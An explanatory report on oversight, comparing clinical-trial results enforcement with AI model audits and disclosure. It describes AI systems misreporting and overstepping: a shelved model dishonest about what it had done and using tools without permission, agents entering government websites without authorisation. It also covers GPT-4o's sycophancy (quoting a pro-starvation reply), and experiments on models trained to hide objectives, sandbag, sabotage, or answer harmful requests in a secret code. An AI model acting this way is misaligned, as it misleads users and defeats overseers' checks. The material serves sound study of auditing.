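| Public naming | Dal-Ré and colleagues | Before and after, in several countries | Filing | Weak: large gains in some countries, almost none in France |
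| Individual reminder | Maruani and colleagues | Randomised trial | Filing | Strong: 24% posted results, against 14% without a reminder |
| Individual notice with a deadline | Ramachandran and colleagues | Follow-up of 57 letters, no comparison group | Filing | Moderate: most recipients filed within weeks |
| Money withheld | Turner and colleagues | Follow-up of one funder's projects | Filing | Weak: the funder also ran the journal |
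| Fines available but unused | DeVito and Goldacre | Count of due trials | Filing | Weak on deterrence: 31% had no results despite the threat |
| Information given to someone with no duty to act | Jones and colleagues | 13 journals, switched over in random order | Accuracy | Strong design but imprecise: 40% matched, against 38% |

There is no strong evidence that any feature reduced bias, and existing reviews don't provide it. *Causes of reporting bias* notes that there is little high-quality evidence on effective interventions. Kien, Nußbaumer and colleagues (2014), in *Barriers to and facilitators of interventions to counter publication bias*, studied what helps or hinders such measures, not whether they work.

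*Clinical trial registration was associated with lower risk of bias* found that registered trials had a lower risk of bias than unregistered ones in five of the six areas examined. A dated registry entry mainly constrains reporting, so a lower risk in so many areas suggests that careful investigators are more likely to register.

### Pressure on individual sponsors

Investigators can easily ignore individual contact when there are no consequences for doing so. At the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, researchers sent 92 investigators report cards on 155 of their trials. Each card showed what the trial lacked and how to fix it. Within a year, six trials had gained a link from the registry to their article, and one of the six had also posted results, according to *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*. Most of the investigators who answered a survey found the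 materials useful, so dislike of the cards probably doesn't explain why so few trials changed. But the trials had ended more than four years earlier, and some of the teams had probably moved on.

Maruani and colleagues' reminders, which concerned a legal duty, did better than the report cards, and Pre-Notices did better still. The response to Pre-Notices stayed high as the FDA sent more of them, and the agency says that over 90% of more than 100 letters led recipients to resolve the problem. The three groups of recipients differed in too many ways to credit the whole gap to the sender's authority, but the order is what one would expect if authority mattered.

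The effect of publicly naming sponsors also seems to have depended on who might act on the information. Large French sponsors barely changed what they did in response to the Oxford tracker, but Britain's Parliament could use it as a list of whom to summon.

A fine that is never imposed can still have some effect, because a sponsor that gets a warning letter knows a fine could follow. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the maximum fine, after inflation adjustments, at $14,724 per study per day. But when campaigners asked the FDA to start imposing fines, it refused, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. A sponsor that has never received a letter has little reason to worry. British universities cleared most of their backlog without facing any fine. The size of the penalty probably mattered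 less than whether a sponsor expected someone to ask about a particular trial by a particular date.

Withholding money works differently because investigators stay unpaid by default, so the funder doesn't have to detect a lapse or start proceedings. In the British programme, 94% of projects commissioned up to 2002 had published a full report or were about to, compared with 98% of later ones. The rate was lower, at 90% (181 of 201 projects), for primary research, which consisted mostly of trials.

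Turner and colleagues worked for the body that managed the programme. The other reasons they give for its success include a journal run by the funder, which published almost all projects whatever their results, and the help the funder's staff gave to projects that fell behind. Turner and colleagues did not measure how long reports took. Delays can be long even when most results eventually appear. *Challenges for funders in monitoring compliance with policies on clinical trials registration* found that only 18 of 62 completed UK trials had reported within a year of ending, although 53 had by March 2019.

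The NIH can also withhold grants but has been reluctant to do so. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of NIH-funded trials were still unpublished a median of 51 months after completion. A government audit in 2022 concluded that the NIH had not ensured that all the trials it funded met the reporting rules, and the NIH has since sent grant recipients more than 300 letters about possible noncompliance. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that trials with NIH or other US government funding have complied less often than industry trials. The British and American funders differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a power to withhold money achieves little if using it requires a special decision each time.

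Journals could have made refusal automatic too, but they applied their rule unevenly. The journals in Jones and colleagues' trial accepted 117 of 251 manuscripts (47%) on trials registered before enrolment, 49 of 135 (36%) on trials registered late, and 7 of 33 (21%) on unregistered trials. The difference between timely and late registration was statistically borderline, and editors may have rejected unregistered trials for other faults. Still, investigators who missed the deadline could apparently regain much of their lost chance of acceptance by registering late. That may help explain why most registered trials in the pooled studies were registered late.

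### How filing can reduce bias

Filing trial results can limit some reporting bias, because a company can't hide a trial whose results are already public. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* traced antidepressant trials and found that all 25 completed in 2004 or later were published, including nine with negative results. Some earlier negative trials stayed unpublished.

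*The relationship between study findings and publication outcome in anesthesia research* found a similar change among trials presented at the annual meetings of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, so its count included trials that never reached a journal. Among trials presented in 2010–2016, those with positive results were still more likely to be published, but their advantage was much smaller than in 2001–2004. Both studies compare earlier trials with later ones, so they can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed.

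Compulsory filing can also inform readers without making articles more honest. In the comparison of 110 trials that Prieto and colleagues cite, the counts of serious adverse events differed between the registry and the journal article for 38 trials, and the registry count was higher in 33 of them. A doctor who checked the registry for one of those 33 trials would have learned of harms that the article left out.

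This kind of filing doesn't prevent outcome switching, because the trial does get published. Many of the changes also seem to favour the treatment. A study of 180 trials in high-impact journals had p-values for 82 major discrepancies, and 54 of those (66%) favoured statistically significant results. Selective reporting can also affect reviews that combine trials. When researchers adjusted 42 statistically significant meta-analyses for suspected selective reporting, eight lost their significance.

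### Does anyone compare the article with the plan?

Outcome switching might persist because few people check the registry. Only a third of the trial reviewers in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* had looked at the registered information. A 2014 study that Prieto and colleagues describe found that the primary outcomes in the registry differed from those in the article for 18 of 39 registered trials in *The BMJ* and 7 of 36 in *JAMA*. Both journals required registration, but their editors evidently let many discrepancies through.

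Yet making it easier for editors to compare a trial's plans with its results, or even doing the comparison for them, has not been enough. PRE-REPORT's data sheets made no detectable difference, and COMPare's 58 letters led to only one formal correction of a trial's outcomes. FDA reviewers could also compare plans with results, but they had no say over what journals printed, and companies still published misleading articles.

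In all these cases, the people who could see a discrepancy either had no power over the article or had no duty to use it. Discrepancy review, which the TARG Meta-Research Group tried on a small scale, came closer to combining power with duty. Authors received the comments while still waiting for the editor's decision, and they addressed most of them. A plausible revised explanation is that switching persists because nobody who controls publication has to resolve the discrepancies, but no randomised trial has yet tested this.

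### Are registered plans too vague to contradict?

A vague plan lets investigators choose a measure later. This freedom seems to matter, because economists who filed detailed plans had better results and p-hacking fell after the SPIRIT guidelines.

However, vague plans are a poor explanation for the discrepancies that checkers have found. A vague plan is hard to contradict, so vagueness should make outcome switching look rarer than it is. In the roughly one-third of trials with a visible discrepancy, the plan was specific enough for someone to notice the change.

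Investigators have also departed from trial protocols, which are much more detailed than registry entries. Cochrane's *Comparison of protocols and registry entries to published reports* reviewed 16 studies, 12 of which used protocols instead of registry entries. In one study, the analysis of the primary outcome differed from the protocol without acknowledgement in 25 of 42 trials, and the handling of missing data differed in 39 of 49. In another, 13 trials had protocols that specified analyses of patient subgroups, and 12 of them reported only some of those analyses or none. More detail makes it easier to check a report against the original plan, but it doesn't restrain investigators who expect nobody to check.

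Some evidence also suggests that the problem is smaller than the number of discrepancies implies. In the review of 600 trials, most trials with an available plan appeared free of bias in the primary outcome. If that is typical, most changes are harmless and there is little bias for either explanation to account for. But investigators whose plans are easy to find may be unusually careful, and other researchers have reported much higher rates of bias. In a 2025 study, researchers suspected biased outcome reporting in 138 of 287 trials. A study of 82 registered stroke trials found that investigators tended to omit or play down outcomes with negative findings and to add or promote those with positive ones. Carelessness or vague wording would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

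Vague plans therefore probably hide some selective reporting, while the visible kind can continue because no one is obliged to act on it. The contrast with filing may reflect where anyone has applied pressure more than how investigators respond to it. According to CenterWatch, the first 58 Pre-Notices all concerned missing filings, not articles that departed from their plans. Missing filings also take much less work to detect than switched outcomes.

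### Conditions for enforcement

Pressure on sponsors to file results worked best where someone could count which results were due. That was easier under the EU rule, which covered most trials on its register, than under the US law. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and the US law did not apply to most of them.

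The enforcer also needs to know whom to contact. Under US law, each covered trial has one responsible party. The Charité researchers had no such designated contact, so they searched old versions of registry entries for e-mail addresses. They wrote to 128 investigators, but only 92 remained in the study after the researchers excluded those they couldn't reach.

Firm dates matter for plans as well as results, because even a detailed plan is of little use to a checker without one. In *Access to unpublished protocols and statistical analysis plans of randomised trials*, researchers asked investigators for their original and final protocols. Most of those they received had no version number or date, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they had the original.

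Finally, some institution must be able to withhold something the sponsor wants and cannot easily get another way. A journal's refusal is weak because investigators can submit the paper elsewhere. A funder that still holds part of the grant has more power, as does a regulator whose approval a company needs to sell its drug. Such institutions have mostly used their power to obtain missing documents. To make articles more accurate, they would also need a specific plan and someone assigned to check each article against it before publication.

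## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Four days later the company began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered people. It published an account of the fault on 29 April and a much fuller one on 2 May. Together they show what OpenAI knew before the release and how little of it people outside the company were told.

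Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, sometimes by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate answers instead of improving them. OpenAI says the updated GPT-4o not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

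### What OpenAI changed in training

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it for launch. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users, and more recent data.

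During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers in several ways, for example on whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The weight it gives to each of these scores, or reward signals, shapes how the model behaves. One of the changes in the April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to ChatGPT's answers. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

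An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 4 points above the candid one. If ratings make up 20% of the score, the candid answer still leads by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.4 points. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight towards agreeable answers could therefore look harmless when tested separately but produce flattery together.

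In its account, OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and didn't describe any experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders have had to take it on trust.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, testing the model on prepared sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

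The A/B test was a poor way to detect flattery. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well on such a test.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly dealt with malicious users. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (invented facts), but used those tests more to track progress than to stop releases. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model.

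Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the update's good scores and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Unlike the peer reviewers in PRE-REPORT, OpenAI had full control over the release, and it had heard the warning. But it seems to have lacked a rule, agreed beforehand, for what to do when testers' impressions conflicted with the numbers.

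### What outsiders could know on each date

| Date (2025) | What OpenAI knew | What outsiders could know |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | It had added the ratings signal. Scores looked good, some testers were uneasy, and no launch test measured sycophancy. | OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy. |
| 24–25 April | It was releasing an update that it expected to be fairly subtle. | They could use the new version, but OpenAI had not actively announced it and its release notes said too little about the changes. |
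| 26–27 April | It was monitoring usage and feedback. By Sunday 27 April it knew the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with each conversation. | They could see flattering replies in their own conversations and in examples that other users shared. |
| 28 April | It began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. | They could notice replies changing, but had no published explanation. |
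| 29 April | It knew about the testers' doubts and the missing test, but mentioned neither in its account. | They learned that OpenAI had relied too much on short-term feedback. |
| 2 May | It was still investigating the causes. | They learned about the new reward signal, the good scores, the testers' doubts and the missing test. |

Outsiders found the fault quickly but had little information to explain it. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed readers to collections of examples and to a change in the system prompt that "may have caused this". The system prompt was one of the few parts of the process that outsiders could examine. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI attributed the fault to training and mentioned the system prompt only as part of the repair.

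OpenAI's account of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. But it presented them as part of its normal method, so readers couldn't tell that the update had added a new signal based on them. Software developer Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" in his blog post *30th April 2025*, and a critic in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called OpenAI's explanation "paper thin". Willison was much happier with the later account, which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage in *2nd May 2025*. OpenAI had already withdrawn the update by then.

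### Which facts would have predicted the flattery

Before 24 April, an outsider would have had good reason to worry if they had known that OpenAI had begun rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings and that none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The ratings could push the model towards flattery, and no launch test would measure how far. Either fact alone would have been much less worrying, because a developer can use ratings safely if its other reward signals are strong enough, and a missing test does little harm if nothing in training encourages the fault.

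Even together, these facts would have justified a warning but not a confident prediction. OpenAI knew both and still launched the update. They also stand out more in hindsight, because a complete list of the changes in April would have included memory and fresher data too, and an outsider reading it might have worried about the wrong change. The testers' doubts would have been a reason to investigate further, but "slightly off" could describe many faults.

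Knowing the exact weights of the reward signals would mostly have helped afterwards. In the invented example, the flattering answer wins once ratings make up more than a third of the total score. Nobody could work out that threshold from the weights alone, because it also depends on how far apart each signal scores the two answers. An auditor with the weights, the reward models and the results of the separate tests could check OpenAI's explanation, ideally by training a copy of the model without the ratings signal.

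Publishing the good results on launch day would not have helped, and would probably have falsely reassured people. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, didn't help either. It explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test of whether the model followed that part.

The episode differs from outcome switching because OpenAI had no sycophancy test result to hide. A test plan filed in advance, like a registry entry, would have exposed the gap only if someone had compared it with the Model Spec, which discouraged sycophancy, and noticed that the plan didn't test for it.

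Outsiders could also have found the flattery without knowing how the model was trained, if OpenAI had given them early access. Ordinary users noticed it within days. But OpenAI's expert testers had access to the model and did not name the fault, so outside testers would have needed to look specifically for sycophancy.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI staff were again worried about a model, and this time the company stopped the release. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), which reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after that report, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

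Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. An Associated Press story in Japan Today, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. The persistence that made the model more useful may therefore have contributed to the fault, although the company did not say which part of its training was responsible.

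OpenAI had published far more about the model it had already released. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on obeying restrictions and on not deceiving users, including a test with a broken search tool. It also has sections on outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. These subjects are close to the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra got worse, so OpenAI may have used some of the same tests on both models.

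Jain's public explanation doesn't settle this, because it contains no test names, scores or pass mark. Even the number of tests is unclear, because Zeff writes of two areas, each of which could cover several tests, while Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, writes of two evaluations. Jain also didn't say whether OpenAI had set "the bar" before it saw the results. If it had, outsiders could hold the next model to the same standard, whereas if staff decided afterwards that the results were too poor, they could be more lenient next time without anyone outside noticing.

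OpenAI writes system cards for major launches, so a model it never launches can easily leave no public record, much like an unpublished trial. This does less harm to the public than hiding a drug trial, because doctors may still be prescribing the drug, whereas OpenAI never released the model. But the model's failure still matters for judging the next model, because a pass after repeated adjustments is weaker evidence than a first-time pass.

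OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. It includes a section called "Blocker Deception", a title that does not appear in the alignment chapter of the September card. OpenAI may have added a test after the GPT-6.1 decision, or it may have renamed or moved an existing one.

### What OpenAI has changed since April 2025

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised that problems with deception, hallucination, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. The GPT-6.1 decision fits that promise, since deception was one of the two faults. But the promise may not have been the main reason. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation.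 An agent that exceeds its instructions is a more obvious danger than a chatbot that flatters, so the GPT-6.1 decision may have been easier to make.

OpenAI describes its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026. Under this process, it tests a model's alignment when staff start using the model internally, before any public release. The document also has a section on disclosing incidents.

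OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding a sycophancy test to its launch process. No section title in the GPT-6 Astra card's chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations or alignment mentions sycophancy. The company could be reporting the test under another title, or running it without publishing the results.

OpenAI also said it might let volunteers try some updates before launch. Its alignment researchers have described a way to catch faults after launch, in which a reasoning model reads conversations and looks for signs that the user was badly served. OpenAI says this can work even when users don't notice a problem. That would help detect flattery, which many people enjoy, but only after it has reached users.

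OpenAI promised that its release notes would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Outsiders reading such a note on 24 April would have learned that the model had changed, but not that it was prone to flattery, which OpenAI had not yet recognised as a limitation. OpenAI also did not promise to disclose new reward signals or to list behaviours it had not tested, so it could keep its promise and still leave out the two facts that would have been the most useful warning.

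## An experiment in finding a model's hidden objective with and without its training data

Researchers can test whether training information helps auditors by planting a fault in a model and varying what the auditors can see. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in a 2025 study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate. Three teams could examine the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team had access to neither and did not find it.

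### How the researchers planted the objective

The researchers invented 52 biases, or mistakes in a reward model's scoring that a language model could exploit. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* gives two examples: higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish, and higher scores for Python code with variable names in a style that Python programmers don't normally use.

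*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about the biases, much as a model learns from web pages. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases when answering. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its objective when asked.

The researchers left five biases out of the second stage to test whether the model had learned the general objective of scoring well with reward models or only separate habits, such as adding chocolate. A model with the general objective would exploit those five too, because according to the documents, doing so would raise its scores. When Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training in a simpler form on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, their model exploited the five omitted biases.

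### What each team could see

VentureBeat reports which teams had the model's weights and training data. The table also shows which teams could use sparse autoencoders, based on chrisg777's notes on the study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into features that people can often label, such as "criticism of regulation".

| Team | Weights | Training data samples | Sparse autoencoders | Found the objective |
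|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, while the other teams had several ways to find the objective. With a sparse autoencoder, an auditor can take an odd answer, such as a lasagne recipe containing chocolate, and see which features were active when the model wrote it. According to the United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, auditors used such features to find the invented documents, sometimes after an ordinary search had failed. In other cases, semantic search, which looks for passages with a similar meaning, worked about as well.

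Another method was to make the model write the user's next message. The researchers had trained the model to conceal its hidden objective only when it wrote as the assistant, and the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed the objective. This happened in only 1.2% of attempts, so an auditor needed to make many. In the replication, the method almost never worked after the model's final stage of training.

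Marks told VentureBeat that such audits took teams a few days. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, recalls one auditor who was much faster. This auditor, the New York member of a team with sparse autoencoders, finished before the team's west coast members had started work. Those members then formed a separate team, which did less well.

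Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the auditors' success "relied heavily" on the samples of training data. This fits how they found the objective, but the results alone can't show it, because every team had either both the data and the weights or neither.

The training data was also unusually helpful because it included documents that described the biases outright. An auditor who found the right document had most of the answer. If a developer's reward model favours flattery by accident, the training data is unlikely to contain a description of that bias. An auditor would have to notice that raters, or the reward model, kept choosing the more flattering answer.

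Four teams and one objective are also very little evidence. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. The teams also differed in skill, as the New York member's speed suggests, and nobody can tell how the fourth team would have done with the data.

### Automated auditors with different tools

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI auditor as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated auditor with chat, data search and interpretability tools found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many auditors run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were both key to success. The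 researchers had used this game while developing the auditor, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on other models.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured the value of training data separately from that of other access. They used 13 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models, eight deliberately harmful and five harmless. An automated auditor gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows how often it caught the harmful models when the researchers set the threshold so that at most 1% or 5% of audits of harmless models raised a false alarm.

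| What the auditor could use | Caught, 1% false alarms | Caught, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and a test adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

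The auditor never had the weights, so this is better evidence for the value of training data than Anthropic's game. The exact percentages are less reliable. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so one high score could change the 1% column considerably. With one large set of tools, the auditor caught 4.2% of harmful models at the stricter threshold and 59.5% at the looser one. But the training data was much more useful than questions in both columns.

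The training data was most useful for working out what to ask the model. One harmful model had learned to answer dangerous requests only when they were written in a secret code. When asked in plain English, it seemed fairly safe. After reading three training examples, the auditor worked out the code, used it to ask how to make a bomb, and got an answer. Without the data, the auditor would have had to guess the code.

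Samples of the training data may not be enough. Another of the harmful models was trained on data in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. An auditor who reads 100 random examples has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no harmful ones. Egler and colleagues found that the auditor could catch this model when it had a tool that summarised the whole dataset.

Detection also depends on how auditors use their access. With only the training data and questions, a single auditor caught 5.6% of the harmful models without any false alarms. A lead auditor that reviewed the work of ten others caught 49.4%.

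### Tests without the training data

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) also tested what auditors can do without training data in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in 56 models. They gave an automated auditor chat access and then added various tools, none of which revealed the training data. The auditor could make ten guesses about each model. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many openings for the audited model to continue.

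Some of these tools worked because they recovered traces of the missing data. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. When a tool made it generate users' messages, it produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the auditor knew what to test.

The tools mostly helped with models that the researchers had trained on documents describing the behaviour. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly against confessing. Tools that examined a model's internal activity did worse overall than the best tools that only used its outputs. This makes it less likely that the weights alone explain the success of Anthropic's three teams, although those teams were people, who may use such tools better.

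Human auditors with access to a model's internals can also fail. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team at the UK AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The team did not know how its colleagues had trained the models. After up to 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five correctly, and had wrongly classified all three harmless models as underperforming deliberately. It got two right once it could train the models itself.

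This task was harder than Anthropic's because the colleagues who made the harmless models had given them odd habits to mislead the auditors. The experiment also had no comparison team with the training data, so it shows that access to the weights isn't always enough, but not that the data would have solved the problem.

Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, without flagging either of two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal the sabotage. GPT-4o's flattery was also in the open, and users noticed it within days.

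Both the harmful fine-tuning study and AuditBench used auditor models from 2025, and newer ones would probably catch more. A more lasting limitation is that researchers planted all the faults on purpose. None of the experiments varied access to the training data for a fault that arose by accident in preference training, as GPT-4o's did.

### Number sequences that pass on a preference

An auditor can read all of a model's training data and still miss the source of a trait. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from text written by a teacher model, even though the text is unrelated to the trait.

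In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue a list of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tune a student model on many of the resulting lists, which never mention cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chooses the cat, and it may also produce replies like "Purrfect!"

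The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. In a simplified example with invented numbers, one weight in that model affects both how often it writes the digit 7 and how often it names the cat as its favourite animal. At first, 10% of its digits are sevens and it names the cat 10% of the time. The teacher that prefers cats behaves as if this weight were higher, so it names the cat 40% of the time and 12% of its digits are sevens. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers raises the same weight until 12% of the student's digits are sevens, which also makes it name the cat more often. In a model with a different starting point, the weight that controls sevens may not affect how often it names the cat.

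Someone reading the lists might notice a few extra sevens but would have no reason to connect them with cats. Real traits don't seem to depend on anything as easy to see. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) describes an experiment with teachers that preferred either ravens or snails. The researchers fixed every number after the first three, so the teachers controlled little more than commas, spacing and the length of the list. The teachers' answers were then identical, character for character, in more than 90% of cases. The students still differed depending on their teacher, but they now leaned away from the teacher's preference instead of towards it.

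Egler and colleagues included a model trained on number lists from a harmful teacher model. Of their eight harmful models, the auditor caught this one least often, even when it had all the training data and every other tool. When it did catch the model, it had often become suspicious of the instruction to reply with only numbers and tried the same wording with harmful requests.

Data lineage would give an auditor a much better lead. An auditor who knew which model had written the lists, and that it shared a starting model with the student, could ask that teacher model about its favourite animal and then test the student for the same preference. They would also need to test for similar traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied teachers with preferences for 30 colours and found that students often moved towards related colours, sometimes more strongly than towards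 the teacher's preferred colour.

Preference training can pass on traits too, because developers often use another model to judge answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), student models learned from the scores of a judge model with a hidden preference for one animal over another. The student acquired the preference in 18 of the 48 combinations of model, judge, task and animals, including six in which it was writing only numbers. An auditor would therefore want to know which model judged the answers as well as which model wrote the training text.

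It is unclear how common this is outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheaper fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If this is right, the risk depends on how the developer fine-tuned the model, which outsiders often don't know. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, but the LoRA paper studied mainly models with public weights because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

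### The case for deeper access, and the objections

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least query access, the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs. Query access gives auditors evidence about the actual system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that query access alone is not enough.

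The experiments support them, at least for faults that are hidden or appear only in special circumstances. A query tests only what the auditor thinks to ask, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model doesn't misbehave in a secret code. Queries can also reveal that a model flatters people but not why, and an auditor who doesn't know the cause may not know whether a developer's fix has removed it.

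Developers can object that deeper access makes theft more likely. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Egler and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on just ten examples was enough to make a model answer harmful questions.

This is a strong objection to handing out weights but a weaker one to showing auditors the training data, which they can use alongside ordinary queries to the model. The main objection to sharing the data is that competitors could learn from a developer's prompts, rater instructions and preference data, and that some of the data may come from users' private conversations. Publishing a reward model's weaknesses could also teach later models to exploit them, since Anthropic's researchers began by training their model on documents about such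 weaknesses. Confidential access would reduce these risks, for example by letting auditors search the data on the developer's computers without copying it.

The auditors would still need to choose the examples themselves. If the developer chose them, it could leave out the most revealing ones, and the 37% calculation would no longer apply because it assumes a random sample.

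## Private model variants and selective scores on the LMArena leaderboard

Developers can choose which test scores to publish, as well as which training data to share. In April 2025, researchers reported that a few large companies had tested many unreleased variants on LMArena, an influential public leaderboard, without having to publish all the scores. Earlier that month, Meta had promoted its new Llama 4 with a score from a different variant than the one people could download.

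### How LMArena turns votes into scores

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena and now called Arena, began in 2023 as a university project. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or for a tie. LMArena calculates scores from these votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models, but each point counts for much less on LMArena's scale. Ignoring ties, a model with a 50-point lead has a 57% chance of winning a vote, and one with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. The formula accounts for the strength of each opponent, so LMArena can compare two models that have never appeared in the same vote.

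Luck in the voting can push a score up or down. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) calculates that luck typically moves the score by about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes (the standard error) when models are evenly matched. After 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points.

### Counting the private variants

Singh and several of the other researchers disclosed in the paper that they worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. The researchers used an automated browser to collect 5,864 conversations on LMArena between January and March 2025, asking the unnamed models what they were and who had trained them. LMArena discards votes when a response reveals the model's identity, so these conversations should not have affected the rankings.

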